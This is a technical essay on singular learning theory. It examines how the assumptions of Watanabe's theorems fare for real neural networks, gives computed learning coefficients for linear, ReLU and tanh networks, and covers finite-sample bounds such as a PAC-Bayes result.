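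The usual reply is that an analytic activation can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely, and Skalse accepts that this makes the lack of analyticity harmless by itself. Many current language models avoid the issue by using smooth activations such as GELU. Skalse objects to combining this approximation with the assumption of infinite data. An analytic approximation to his loss is flatter around the singular point, and a random walk easily gets stuck in that flat region. The theorem describes what happens once n is large enough for the flat region to matter, and that region may be an artefact of the approximation.

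One can put numbers on the rejoinder with a loss of similar shape, on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1:

K(a, b) = a²b² / (a² + b² + δ²).

The loss vanishes along both axes, and δ sets how smooth it is where they cross, at the origin. When δ = 0 the loss is not analytic there. The near-perfect settings, those with K ≤ 1/n, form two strips of nearly constant width. About 10 per cent of them lie in the inner square where |a| and |b| are below 0.1, and that share does not grow with n. For any δ above zero the loss is analytic, the strips widen towards the crossing, and in the limit of infinite data the inner square contains almost all the near-perfect volume. But with δ = 0.1 the share reaches one half only at about 10^17 examples, and with δ = 0.01 at about 10^143. As δ shrinks, the smooth loss gets closer to the non-analytic one, but its asymptotic behaviour becomes less relevant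 to real datasets.

This example is unfavourable to the theory because λ is 1/2 all along the valleys, so the crossing's only advantage comes from its multiplicity. If a crossing had a lower λ than its surroundings, its advantage would grow as a power of n, and it would dominate at a much smaller n. Skalse's objection therefore applies to the claim that singular points dominate in practice, not to the formulas for analytic models.

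The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a related difficulty that also affects analytic losses. The asymptotic formula requires the singularity to be exact in the infinite-data limit. Suppose a tiny term is added to the loss a²b², giving K = a²b² + τ(a² + b²) with τ equal to one billionth. For any τ above zero, λ is 1, the regular value. Yet with 50,000 examples the extra term changes the total log-likelihood by at most 0.0001 nats, so the model behaves as if λ were 1/2 with multiplicity 2. A network trained on real data may well have only approximate degeneracies of this kind, in which case the limit gives the wrong λ and the useful quantity is an effective λ at the scale 1/n.

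### Compactness

Watanabe uses compactness to cover the parameter space with a finite number of the new coordinate systems. The ratios (h+1)/(2k) therefore have a smallest value, and λ is positive. Compactness also ensures that some parameter setting attains the lowest loss.

Networks trained to classify often have no finite weights that minimize the loss. Suppose x is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the correct label is the sign of x, and the model has one weight w and gives the correct label probability 1/(1 + e^(−w|x|)). Every prediction is right when w is positive, and increasing w makes each one more confident, so the loss keeps falling. For large w the loss is about 0.82/w, which approaches zero but doesn't reach it at any finite w.

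The error then depends on how one treats large weights. Three choices, evaluated at 50,000 examples, show the range:

| Treatment of w | Error on new data for large n | At n = 50,000, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior on weights from −10 to 10 | 0.082 + 1/n | 0.082 |
| Standard normal prior | about 0.88/n^(1/3) | 0.024 |
| Cauchy prior, whose tails fall off as 1/w² | about 1/n | 0.00002 |

Only the uniform prior satisfies the compactness assumption, and it gives the worst error because the best weight it allows is w = 10. Its λ is 1, twice the usual upper bound of d/2, which applies only when the best setting is in the interior of the allowed set. With the normal prior, the prior probability of a near-perfect setting shrinks faster than any power of ε, so λ is effectively infinite. With the Cauchy prior, the effective λ is 1, and heavier tails would make it smaller. In this model the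 tails of the prior determine λ, whereas in the compact theory λ is the same for every prior that is positive on the optimal settings.

Real classifiers resemble this model once they label every training example correctly. Scaling up the final layer then lowers the training loss further, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights as long as training continues. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, corresponds to a normal prior and limits this growth. Random label errors also help, because an overconfident model has a large loss on each wrong label, so the best weight is finite.

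Any training run ends with finite weights, so one can always choose a box large enough to contain them and treat that box as a compact parameter space. The choice of box can still affect λ. A pair of weights can be rescaled without changing the function along curves that run off to infinity, so every box cuts these curves. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, makes this point for networks whose activation raises its input to a fixed power. If the extra degeneracy at a given function occurs only on the boundary of the box, λ depends on the shape of the boundary there. A box also excludes any solution that a network approaches only as some weights grow without limit. In the comments under *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the reply to a question about SGD is that if the prior is confined to a compact subset, the singularities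 inside that subset control the behavior. That is correct, but the answer then depends on which subset training explores.

### Independent and identically distributed data

The proof uses independence to show that the noise process ξ converges to a Gaussian process, a form of the central limit theorem. It uses identical distribution to define K(w) as an average over one fixed source of data. Training sets for large models violate both assumptions in several ways, with different consequences.

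In text, each word depends on the words before it. Treating whole documents as the examples restores independence, but n is then the number of documents, which may be a thousand times smaller than the number of words, and λ/n is the error per document. A curated mixture of sources is itself a single distribution, so it fits the theorems if the examples are drawn at random from it. Changing the proportions during training violates the assumption of a single distribution, because the later data then define a different K.

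Watanabe also covers exchangeable data, meaning examples whose order carries no information. A theorem of de Finetti, Hewitt and Savage represents such examples as independent draws from a distribution that is itself random, so the theory can be applied to whichever distribution was drawn. This approximately covers shuffled documents, but not the words within each document.

If every example appears k times in the dataset, a Bayesian learner raises each likelihood to the power k, which is equivalent to setting the inverse temperature β to k. The Gibbs error becomes (λ/k + ν(k))/n, where n counts only the distinct examples. Duplicated web pages therefore reduce the λ term but leave the fluctuation term. Repeated passes over the data by SGD instead give the optimizer more time to fit the same dataset, and the Bayesian formulas have no variable for training time.

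The theorems of Watanabe, Nagayasu and Aoyagi all assume independent examples, so which parts of the theory would survive weaker forms of dependence is a conjecture based on the structure of the proof. Suppose the central limit theorem still holds but the noise ξ has a different variance. The two Gibbs errors would still add up to 2λ/n, since that holds for any ξ. But the link between ξ and the posterior variance of the log-likelihoods would break, because the proof obtains it by equating the variance of ξ with the variance of a single example. WAIC would then misjudge the gap between training and test loss. Duplicated data are the simplest example of this effect. Skalse mentions that there are ways to relax the independence assumption but does not describe them.

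One result needs no assumption about the source of the data. On any sequence x₁, …, x_n, the Bayesian predictor's losses on successive examples add up to F_n. And for any set U of parameter settings with prior probability φ(U),

F_n ≤ (the largest total loss on the sequence of any setting in U) − log φ(U).

If 0.1% of the prior mass fits the sequence to within 1 nat of the best setting, the Bayesian predictor's total log loss is at most 1 + ln 1000 ≈ 7.9 nats higher than that setting's. A large volume of good settings therefore still guarantees good prediction as the sequence unfolds, even for text or data chosen by an adversary. This volume is measured on the sequence that actually occurred, and it need not shrink as n^(−λ).

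In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) make the same separation in a more abstract setting. The Solomonoff distribution assigns a probability to a string by adding up all the programs whose output begins with it, each weighted by 2^(−program length). For any computable Bayesian model that meets some mild conditions, they construct a program that samples from the model. The program's probability for a string agrees with the model's Z_n to within a factor of about 5, regardless of the string or its length. The Solomonoff code length of any data is therefore at most F_n plus a constant. They need independent data only for the last step, replacing F_n with Watanabe's expansion in λ log n.

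The hardest case is data that depend on the model. A system that learns from the results of its own actions partly determines what data it gets. For example, a learner choosing between two slot machines may soon settle on the first. After a million plays it may have tried the second machine only ten times, and its posterior for that machine's payout is as wide as it was after those ten tries. The number of examples is a million in one direction of parameter space and ten in another, so no single λ log n describes the penalty. The same kind of problem arises when language models train on their own outputs or on web text that earlier models wrote. The bound on total loss along the sequence still applies, but there is no longer a fixed distribution to define the error on new data.

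The five assumptions compare as follows for large networks:

| Assumption | Status in practice | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable truth | Almost never holds exactly | Nothing essential if relatively finite variance holds: the exact law remains, counted from L₀ |
| Relatively finite variance | Unknown for large networks; fails when different distributions tie for best | The exact λ/n law; rates of n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/2) in two solved cases, and no general law |
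| Analytic K(w) | Holds for smooth activations, fails for ReLU | The exact law in general; an upper bound remains for realizable ReLU networks |
| Compact parameter space | True of any finite run, but with no natural boundary | The exact law; the prior's tails can set the rate, and no general law is known |
| Independent, identically distributed data | Fails for words in a text, changing mixtures and data that depend on the model | The exact law; an upper bound on total loss along the sequence remains, with no guarantee for new data |

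## Computed learning coefficients as networks get wider and deeper

For singularities to explain why large networks predict well, λ must stay small as added weights increase d/2. Theorists can test this wherever they know λ or have an upper bound on it. In nearly all such cases, the true function is itself a network, usually smaller than the model that learns it.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It can only compute a linear map, which a single matrix could represent, so the extra parameters are redundant. The geometry is still complicated because many sequences of matrices have the same product. Aoyagi found the learning coefficient λ for any depth and any layer widths.

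Let H be the width of a layer, counting the input and the output as layers, and let r be the rank of the true linear map. Each layer has a surplus Δ = H − r. The formula uses only the narrower layers. It selects ℓ + 1 of them, all with smaller surpluses than the layers left out. Their surpluses add up to S, with S ≥ ℓΔ for each selected layer and S < ℓΔ for each of the others. Then

λ = ½[r(H_in + H_out) − r²] + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ΣΔ² + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

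where the sum runs over the selected layers, M is S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and a = S − ℓ(M − 1). The multiplicity is m = a(ℓ − a) + 1. The first term is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank r. The next two are the price of the surplus width, and the last is a rounding correction.

Suppose every layer has width 100, the true map has rank 10, and there are no biases. All the surpluses are 90, so the formula selects every layer, and the first term is 950. With one weight matrix, S = 180 and λ = 950 + 8,100 − 4,050 = 5,000, which is half the number of entries. With two, S = 270 and λ = 950 + 9,112.5 − 6,075 = 3,987.5. Deeper networks continue the pattern:

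| Weight matrices | d/2 | λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 | 1 |
| 90 | 450,000 | 2,997.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,997.5 | 81,901 |

λ is exactly 2,997.5 for networks with 90 or more matrices. Adding biases to every layer raises each λ in the table by 50, half the output width, regardless of depth.

All of these networks can compute every 100×100 matrix. λ falls with depth because deeper networks put more prior volume near low-rank matrices. The Bayes error is therefore 36 per cent lower at ten layers than at one. Maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares at every depth, so its error stays at about 5,000/n.

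How much depth lowers λ also depends on the rank of the true map. If the true map has full rank, 100, then λ is 5,000 at every depth. If the true map is zero, λ falls toward 2,525 as depth grows. Depth can therefore reduce λ by at most about half from its value for a single matrix. Aoyagi cites this reduction as one theoretical reason deep linear networks work well, but it helps only a Bayesian learner whose target has low rank.

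Furman and Lau (2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*) applied the formula to random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths between 100 and 2,000, and λ again fell with depth. Part of that fall probably comes from how they sampled the networks. In a deeper network, the narrowest layer is likely to be narrower, and the true rank cannot exceed that layer's width.

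For extremely deep networks, the large-n formula for the average penalty, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, is also accurate only when the dataset is very large. With 1,000 matrices and 50,000 examples, λ log n is about 32,000 nats and (m − 1) log log n is about 195,000, so the formula gives a negative penalty. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative, so the bounded term that the formula omits must be at least 160,000 nats.

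A chain of single weights shows what the bounded term can contain. The output is the input times the product of ten weights, each uniform between −1 and 1. If the true slope is zero, the loss is the square of the product, with λ = 1/2 and m = 10. At 50,000 examples, about 95 per cent of the prior fits near-perfectly, compared with 0.4 per cent for a single weight, because the product of the ten weights is usually close to zero. If the true slope is 0.5, both models have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, but the chain has about ten million times less prior density at that slope, which adds 16 nats to its bounded term at every n.

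Width works in the opposite direction from depth. Take two matrices with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a true rank of 10, and vary the hidden layer between them:

| Hidden width | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,387.5 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 190 | 19,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

At width 10 the network is just wide enough to represent the true function, and λ is close to d/2. Extra width raises λ until it levels off at 5,000, the value for a single matrix, whereas BIC's penalty would keep growing with every added unit. So for a Bayesian learner, overparameterizing a linear network increases λ only up to a limit set by the functions the network can express.

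### ReLU networks

Nobody has an exact formula for the learning coefficient of deep ReLU networks, but Nagayasu and Watanabe have an upper bound. They assume that the true function is a ReLU network and that the learning network is at least as deep. They also assume that each hidden layer of the learning network is at least as wide as the matching layer of the true network, and that any extra layers are at least as wide as the true network's last hidden layer.

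Their proof starts from the fact that the average free energy is at most

nS − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

where S is the entropy of the truth and the integral may run over any subset of the parameters the prior allows. Leaving parameters out can only raise the bound. So it is enough to find one large set on which K(w) is at most a constant divided by n. The logarithm of that set's volume then bounds the penalty.

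They build the set in three steps:

1. One block of the learning network copies the true network. Its weights and biases must match the true values to within 1/√n.
2. Every surplus unit gets negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are outputs of other ReLU units, which are never negative, so the unit always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any values.
3. In each surplus layer, the block that carries the signal has weights near the identity matrix and positive biases. The signal stays positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the layer acts as an invertible linear map. The final layer undoes these maps.

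Only the parameters in the copy of the true network, including those in the final layer, need precision that increases with n. The rest can vary within ranges of fixed size. Each parameter in the copy contributes a factor of n^(−1/2) to the volume, so the penalty grows at most as λ_ReLU log n, where λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network, regardless of the learning network's size.

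The second step fails in the first hidden layer if inputs can be arbitrarily large and negative, because a unit with negative weights then switches on for some of them. The outgoing weights of the surplus units in that layer must then also be within 1/√n of zero. This raises the bound by half the number of weights from those units to the true units of the next layer. The increase disappears if the inputs are bounded or never negative.

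If an MNIST-sized network has 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and 10 outputs, and the true network is of the same kind but has 20 hidden units, then the true network has 15,910 parameters and λ_ReLU is half that, 7,955. For the 600-unit network, d/2 is 238,505. If the inputs were unbounded, the 5,800 outgoing weights of the 580 surplus units would add 2,900, for a total of 10,855.

Pixel values are bounded, so the smaller number applies in the limit. It is less useful at realistic sample sizes because the bounded term grows with the number of surplus units. The construction requires 455,300 incoming weights and biases to be negative. Under a prior symmetric about zero, each adds log 2 to the bounded term, for a total of about 316,000 nats, whereas 7,955 log n is only 86,000 nats at 50,000 examples. Leaving the incoming weights free and holding the 5,800 outgoing weights near zero instead adds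 only about 31,000 nats. Making the incoming weights and biases negative gives the smaller total only beyond about 10^47 examples, so for any real dataset the relevant figure from these two constructions is 10,855. That is still under 5 per cent of d/2, but it grows by 5 with each added hidden unit.

Aoyagi has also derived λ for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The hidden units divide into groups, and λ is the sum over groups of the value for a two-layer linear network with one extra input for the bias. From this Aoyagi concludes that ReLU networks behave like linear ones and benefit from depth in the same way. But the theorem covers only one hidden layer, so it doesn't show that λ falls as ReLU networks get deeper. Nagayasu and Watanabe's result is weaker but does cover depth, showing that surplus layers leave the bound unchanged.

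### One hidden layer with a smooth activation

A tanh unit contributes zero over a whole range of inputs only if its incoming or outgoing weights are zero, so it can't be silenced by sign. In the simplest case, one can work out by hand which way of neutralizing surplus units adds least to the learning coefficient.

Suppose the model has one input, one output and H hidden units, with output Σ a_h tanh(b_h x), and the true function is zero. Because tanh is odd, its power series contains only odd powers of x, so the coefficient of x^s in the network's output is proportional to Σ a_h b_h^s for odd s. The learner has to make every coefficient smaller than about n^(−1/2).

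Suppose all the input weights b_h are below n^(−t) for some small t. This uses up H·t·log n nats of prior volume. In return, the coefficient of x^s shrinks to about n^(−ts) without further effort. Coefficients with ts above one half are then already small enough, and each of the others costs a further (½ − ts) log n. If k coefficients remain, the total is

(Ht + k/2 − k²t) log n,

because the first k odd numbers add up to k². For H = 100 the best choice is k = 10, where the terms in t cancel and the total is 5 log n. So the bound on λ is 5, compared with a d/2 of 100.

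The bound is exact for this model. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) gives λ as 5 at 100 hidden units and 50 at 10,000, so λ grows roughly as half the square root of the width. It is far below d/2 but, unlike in the linear network, it keeps growing with width without limit. Watanabe's upper bound for networks with several inputs and outputs also grows with width.

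Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extends this kind of calculation to a broad class of smooth activations, including swish, and to true networks with hidden units of their own. With N inputs, M outputs, H hidden units and H* true hidden units, the bound is

2λ ≤ (M + N)H* + the number of items bought.

The first term is the parameter count of the true network. Kurumadani explains the second as a count of coefficients in the network's power series. Each order s at which the activation has a nonzero derivative at zero contributes M coefficients for each way of forming a product of s inputs. The count starts at the lowest order and stops when the orders of the counted coefficients sum to N(H − H*), the number of surplus input weights, or when it reaches M(H − H*) coefficients. With one input, one output and 100 surplus tanh units,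 the orders 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 sum to 100. That makes ten coefficients, so λ ≤ 5 as before.

For a tanh version of the MNIST-sized network without biases, and a truth with 20 hidden units, the first term is 15,880. The budget is 454,720 and 7,840 items are available at a price of 1, so the limit of 5,800 items is easily reached and λ ≤ (15,880 + 5,800)/2 = 10,840. This is almost the same as the figure for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs, and for the same reason. With hundreds of inputs and only ten outputs, setting a surplus unit's ten outgoing weights to zero removes it while constraining the fewest weights. Each added unit raises the bound by 5, whereas it raises d/2 by 397. At a width of 10,000 the bound on λ is 57,840. With 50,000 training examples, the resulting bound on the Bayes error would exceed 1 nat and no longer guarantee a small error.

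With one input, these bounds agree with the exact values of λ for tanh. When the truth has hidden units, the surplus units can either have all their weights set to zero or copy the input weights of a true unit, and the two choices have to be compared. With one output, copying a true unit gives a bound at least as low when there are up to nine surplus units, and zero weights do better when there are more. With several inputs, the bound can be too high because the proof examines only part of the neighbourhood of one solution, and the rest can contain points that are more degenerate. For a two-matrix linear network of width 100 and a true map of zero, the bound is 5,000 and the exact value is 3,750.

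### How far exact methods reach

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large networks with less memory and compute, freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) shows that if the output is a single number and responds linearly to the correction, λ usually equals that of a two-layer linear network. For a correction of rank 8 to a 1,000×1,000 matrix, which has 16,000 parameters, the paper's formula gives λ = 3,992 when the true function requires no correction and 7,968 when it requires one of rank 8.

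The formula holds as long as the data can distinguish the corrections the adapter can express. Otherwise λ also depends on the frozen network, through the activations entering the adapted layer and the output's sensitivity to that layer. Ferry and colleagues therefore conclude that the adapted layer alone does not determine λ.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly near a given point for any two-parameter model whose loss behaves like a polynomial there. The paper applies it to small networks that square their activations and use the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer. At the point where both parameters are zero, λ was 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two and 3/124 for five.

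In this example, depth lowers λ by raising the parameters to higher powers, which flattens the loss around zero. The number of parameters never changes and the true function is always zero, so the example gives little evidence about surplus parameters in general. The algorithm also quickly becomes slow. The five-layer case took almost four minutes, and with a fourth-power activation, the four-layer case did not finish within an hour. The algorithm is far too slow to compute λ exactly for a network with thousands of free parameters.

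### The size of the true network

The values of λ above are small mainly because the true function is simple relative to the network that learns it. Graziani studies networks whose activation raises its input to a fixed power, and shows that λ is exactly half the number of parameters left after subtracting the symmetries if the true function needs every unit and the network's output changes to first order under every parameter change except the symmetries. Under these conditions, λ would be almost d/2 in a network the size of the MNIST example, because there are so few rescaling symmetries.

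λ is strictly lower at exceptional points, where some further change of parameters has no first-order effect on the output. These points correspond to a negligible share of the functions a network can express. The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit and output b·a²·x², for which λ is 1/4 if the true function is zero and 1/2 otherwise.

These calculations answer much of Murfet's question (i), how any overparameterized model can generalize. If a small network generates the data, a Bayesian learner with a much larger network has a learning coefficient set roughly by the small network's parameters, plus a term for surplus width that is far below d/2. The argument is asymptotic, and the size of that term depends on the activation function, but the calculations agree on this overall result.

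These results do not give λ for any real dataset, because nobody knows the smallest network that generates photographs or human text. Nagayasu and Watanabe point out that their bound still holds if some small network's divergence from the truth shrinks faster than 1/n. Their argument also works with any reference network that has D parameters and a divergence of ε from the truth, and the penalty is then at most about nε + (D/2) log n, plus the bounded term. A larger reference network reduces nε but increases (D/2) log n.

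If the same kind of bound holds for classification, it can be lower than the 115,000-nat loss of random guessing on MNIST only if a network with fewer than about 21,000 parameters comes close to the true distribution. That is plausible for handwritten digits. For the text that trains a large language model, the smallest adequate network might be as large as the model itself, and these calculations would then give no reason to expect λ to be well below d/2.

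## Bounds and corrections at finite sample size

The learning coefficients computed so far describe a fixed model as the sample size n goes to infinity. The last term in the expansion of the free energy stays bounded as n grows, but the bound depends on the model and can grow with the number of parameters d. When d is much larger than n, a term proportional to d can exceed λ log n, and λ is then a poor guide to the free energy. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* traces the problem to Watanabe's proof, which compares losses on the sample with losses on new data through uniform laws of large numbers. These laws need n to be large relative to the variety of functions the model can express.

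The infinite-data limit also leaves out most of the puzzle, which is why networks generalize from so few examples. The VC dimension D of a binary classifier is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. If D is finite, a learner that minimizes training error comes within ε of the best classifier in the model after about D/ε² examples. So any such model generalizes with enough data, whether or not it is singular. For a network with 477,010 parameters, D is at least of that order, and coming within ε = 0.1 would need about 48 million examples, but in practice 50,000 are enough.

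### A loss with two scales

A loss with one parameter shows how far a finite sample can be from the limit. Let

K(w) = εw² + w⁴,

with a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 and a small positive ε. Close to zero the first term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and the model is regular. But the quartic term is larger wherever w² exceeds ε. With n examples, the settings that the data have not ruled out reach to about w = n^(−1/4), so the learner notices the quadratic term only once n approaches 1/ε². Below that, the posterior behaves as if the loss were w⁴, for which λ = 1/4.

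One can define an effective λ at each n as the rate at which the penalty −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw grows with log n. Integration by parts gives

λ(n) = 1/4 + ½ εn⟨w²⟩,

where ⟨w²⟩ is the average of w² under the density proportional to exp(−nK). With ε = 0.001 the values are:

| n | Effective λ | Penalty, in nats | ½ log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 2.43 | 4.61 |
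| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 3.83 | 6.91 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.49 | 5.88 | 9.21 |

The gap between the last two columns is the bounded term. It settles at −3.33 nats as n grows, and most of it comes from ½ log ε.

Summing 10,000 such losses, one per parameter, gives a true λ of 5,000 and a bounded term that tends to −33,300 nats. At 10,000 examples, λ log n is about 46,000 nats, but the actual penalty is about 24,000. Ignoring sampling noise, the Bayes error is about 0.27 nats, while the λ/n law predicts 0.5.

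### Vaintrob's objections

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on the interpretability of neural networks, makes two objections in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, and the toy loss illustrates both. The first is that networks have so many parameters that small errors per parameter add up to a large error in the expansion. He argues that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed before the limit applies grows exponentially with some power of d. One bound for ReLU networks in the previous section had a similar problem, becoming the better of two only beyond about 10^47 examples.

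Vaintrob's other objection is that real singularities are only approximate. In the toy loss, w⁴ stands for the idealized loss and εw² for whatever the idealization leaves out. His examples of what gets left out include the difference between a discrete and a continuous Fourier transform, the error when sigmoid units approximate a polynomial, and numerical rounding. Almost any small change to a singular loss removes its singularities, except those that come from exact symmetries of the architecture, so the true limit for a real network may be close to d/2.

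Vaintrob concedes that the two objections aren't strong by themselves, because theories of complex systems often work long before their worst-case guarantees apply. He therefore offers two cases in which he thinks the singular prediction fails outright.

The first is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a prime. Such networks often memorize the training examples and generalize only much later, a delay called grokking. Vaintrob relies on a published analysis that uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting units with one typical unit. The analysis predicts, and experiments confirm, that each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution. The leading part of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, given by a numerical integral over that distribution. This amount is not determined by the neighbourhood of any singular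 point, and it need not be rational, whereas λ always is.

The second case is a product of two thin matrices trained to match a given weight matrix W, a simplified picture of LoRA fine-tuning. The formula for λ assumes that some singular values of W (the factors by which it stretches different directions) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob reports that in trained networks most of them follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. From the hundredth value on, neighbours then differ by at most half a per cent, so no clear gap separates the values to treat as zero from the rest. He concludes that no cutoff gives the right free energy, even to first order, but he omits the calculation.

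*Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, also by Vaintrob, analyzes an exactly singular model. The network has one input, 128 tanh units without biases, one output and 256 parameters, and the true function is zero. Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed inputs. The coefficients shrink so quickly with degree that the high-degree terms change the loss too little to detect from n samples. The number of detectable terms grows roughly as the square of log n, and each should add at most 1/2 to the effective λ. His sampling experiment found the predicted quadratic growth in log n, and he extrapolated that the effective λ would reach its limit only at an astronomically large n.

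He wrongly took that limit to be 64, half the width. Commenters and Watanabe pointed out that λ is much smaller, and the calculation for tanh units in the previous section gives about 5.7 at this width. By Vaintrob's count, reaching that value takes 11 or 12 detectable terms instead of 128, which reduces the logarithm of the required sample size by a factor of about 3.4. Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remains, because λ still grows with width while the effective value at a given n doesn't. One commenter noted that this depends on the activation. In a two-layer linear network, λ levels off as the width grows, so the argument does not apply.

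In this example, as in the toy loss, the finite-sample behaviour is better than the limit predicts. Vaintrob regards the effective λ as the quantity that matters for generalization at a given data size. *My impression of singular learning theory* gives a similar reply to the objection about approximate singularities, which is that a version of the low-complexity result still holds if many of a model's functions are very similar but not identical.

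Under this reply, degeneracy still lowers complexity, but the theory predicts less. Algebraic geometry gives λ from the exact shape of the loss at its minimum, and it has no formula for the effective value at n = 50,000. The effective λ also changes with n, so a value measured on one dataset does not predict the error on a dataset ten times larger. In the toy loss, measurements below 10,000 examples would not reveal that λ eventually doubles.

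In the large-sample limit that the theorems describe, disagreement between draws from the posterior shrinks as 1/n. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured this disagreement in image classifiers trained on increasing shares of their datasets. It followed power laws in n, but the exponent varied with the architecture, the optimizer and the method of estimating uncertainty. In one setup, which combined random dropout of units with an optimizer that seeks flat minima, disagreement rose with more data. Most of these methods only approximate a posterior, so the result is weak evidence about exact Bayesian learning, but it shows that one can't assume 1/n behaviour for networks as people train them.

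### A bound that holds at every sample size

In April 2026 Chenyang Wang and Yun Yang proved an upper bound on the error that holds for any n and any d. Their learner draws its parameters at random from a Gibbs posterior, which weights the prior by exp(−ωn × training loss). The learning rate ω plays the role of the inverse temperature β. Their result is a PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound, a type that bounds the average error of such random draws.

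Write R(w) for the excess risk, which is how much worse w does on new data than the best setting w₀, on average. Write ℓ(w) for the same difference on a single random example. Wang and Yang assume that for some constants L and b, and every ω between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b),

E[exp(ω(ℓ(w) − R(w)))] ≤ exp(ω² L R(w)/2).

This is a Bernstein-type condition. For small ω it implies that the variance of ℓ(w) is at most L times its mean. This is close to relatively finite variance, so it also fails when parameter settings that make different predictions tie for best. For a regression model that contains the true function, with predictions within ±B and noise of standard deviation σ, they prove that the condition holds with L = 32B² + 4σ². For two-class problems with logistic loss, they prove it only near the true function, and only if no label is more certain than 1 − τ. In that case L = 8/(τ(1 − τ)),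 about 800 for τ = 0.01, so the guarantee weakens as the labels become more certain.

The condition controls deviations in both directions, and the proof uses each direction once:

1. With a negative exponent, it bounds the posterior's true risk by its training loss plus a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior. The Gibbs posterior minimizes exactly this sum, so the bound still holds if any other distribution ρ takes its place on the right-hand side.
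2. With a positive exponent, the condition bounds the training loss of ρ by its true risk, plus another penalty of the same kind.
3. Wang and Yang then choose ρ to be the posterior that a learner would form if it knew the true risk of every setting. The risk and the penalties merge into one integral that no longer involves the training data.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess risk of a draw is at most

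2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · [ −log ∫ exp(−cnR(w)) φ(w) dw + log(2/δ) ],

where c = ω(1 + ωL/2)/2. The integral measures how much of the prior lies on nearly optimal settings, so the volume law turns its negative logarithm into λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant that does not depend on n. Parameter counting would give (d/2) log n instead. At no point does the proof need a uniform law of large numbers, which is why it can allow d to exceed n.

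The bound's leading term is λ log n/n, which is larger than the exact rate by a factor of log n. The bound also requires ω to be below 2/L. For regression with normal noise, the ordinary Bayesian posterior has ω = 1/(2σ²), while 2/L is 1/(16B² + 2σ²), which is always smaller. With this L, the theorem therefore never covers the ordinary posterior. When B = σ = 1, it covers only posteriors whose temperature is more than nine times that of the ordinary posterior.

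### The size of the constant

Wang and Yang work out the constant λ for matrix completion, in which the learner fills in a large table from noisy samples of its entries, as recommender systems do with users' ratings. The model represents the table as UV, the product of two thin matrices with inner width H. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table with H = 20 and a true rank of 2, the model has 40,000 parameters. Parameter counting therefore gives d/2 = 20,000, while their formula gives λ = 10,939.5, about 45% less.

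The constant is much larger. Its stated order is H² times the sum of the table's dimensions, times a logarithm, and H² times that sum is already 800,000 here. With the explicit factors from the proof, the constant's first term alone is about 109 million. The term λ log n would reach that size at about 10^4,340 examples.

Suppose that the noise has variance 1, the true entries lie between −½ and ½, and the learner's predictions stay within ±1. No squared error can then exceed 2.25. The best choice of ω makes the factor in front of the bracket 144/n, so the bound falls below 2.25 only with more than about 7 billion observations, or 7,000 for every entry of the table.

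Most of that number comes from the proof rather than the model, because the proof loses some prior volume at each step in a long chain of coordinate changes. One can instead estimate the integral directly. Suppose every entry of U and V has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and the true table has factors comfortably inside that range. One can then restrict the integral to settings where the 18 surplus rows of V are within 0.02 of zero, the 4,000 entries that build the true table are within 0.02 of their correct values, and the surplus columns of U take any values. This confines 22,000 entries to a fiftieth of their range, which contributes 22,000 × log 50, or about 86,000 nats, to the estimate. The remaining misfit adds at most a few hundred nats for n up to ten million.

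With this estimate, the bound becomes informative at about 5.5 million observations. The estimate is even smaller than λ log n, which on its own would require about 11 million. But 5.5 million is still more than five times the number of entries in the matrix, and matrix completion is meant to predict unobserved entries. Most of the remaining gap comes from the factor of 144.

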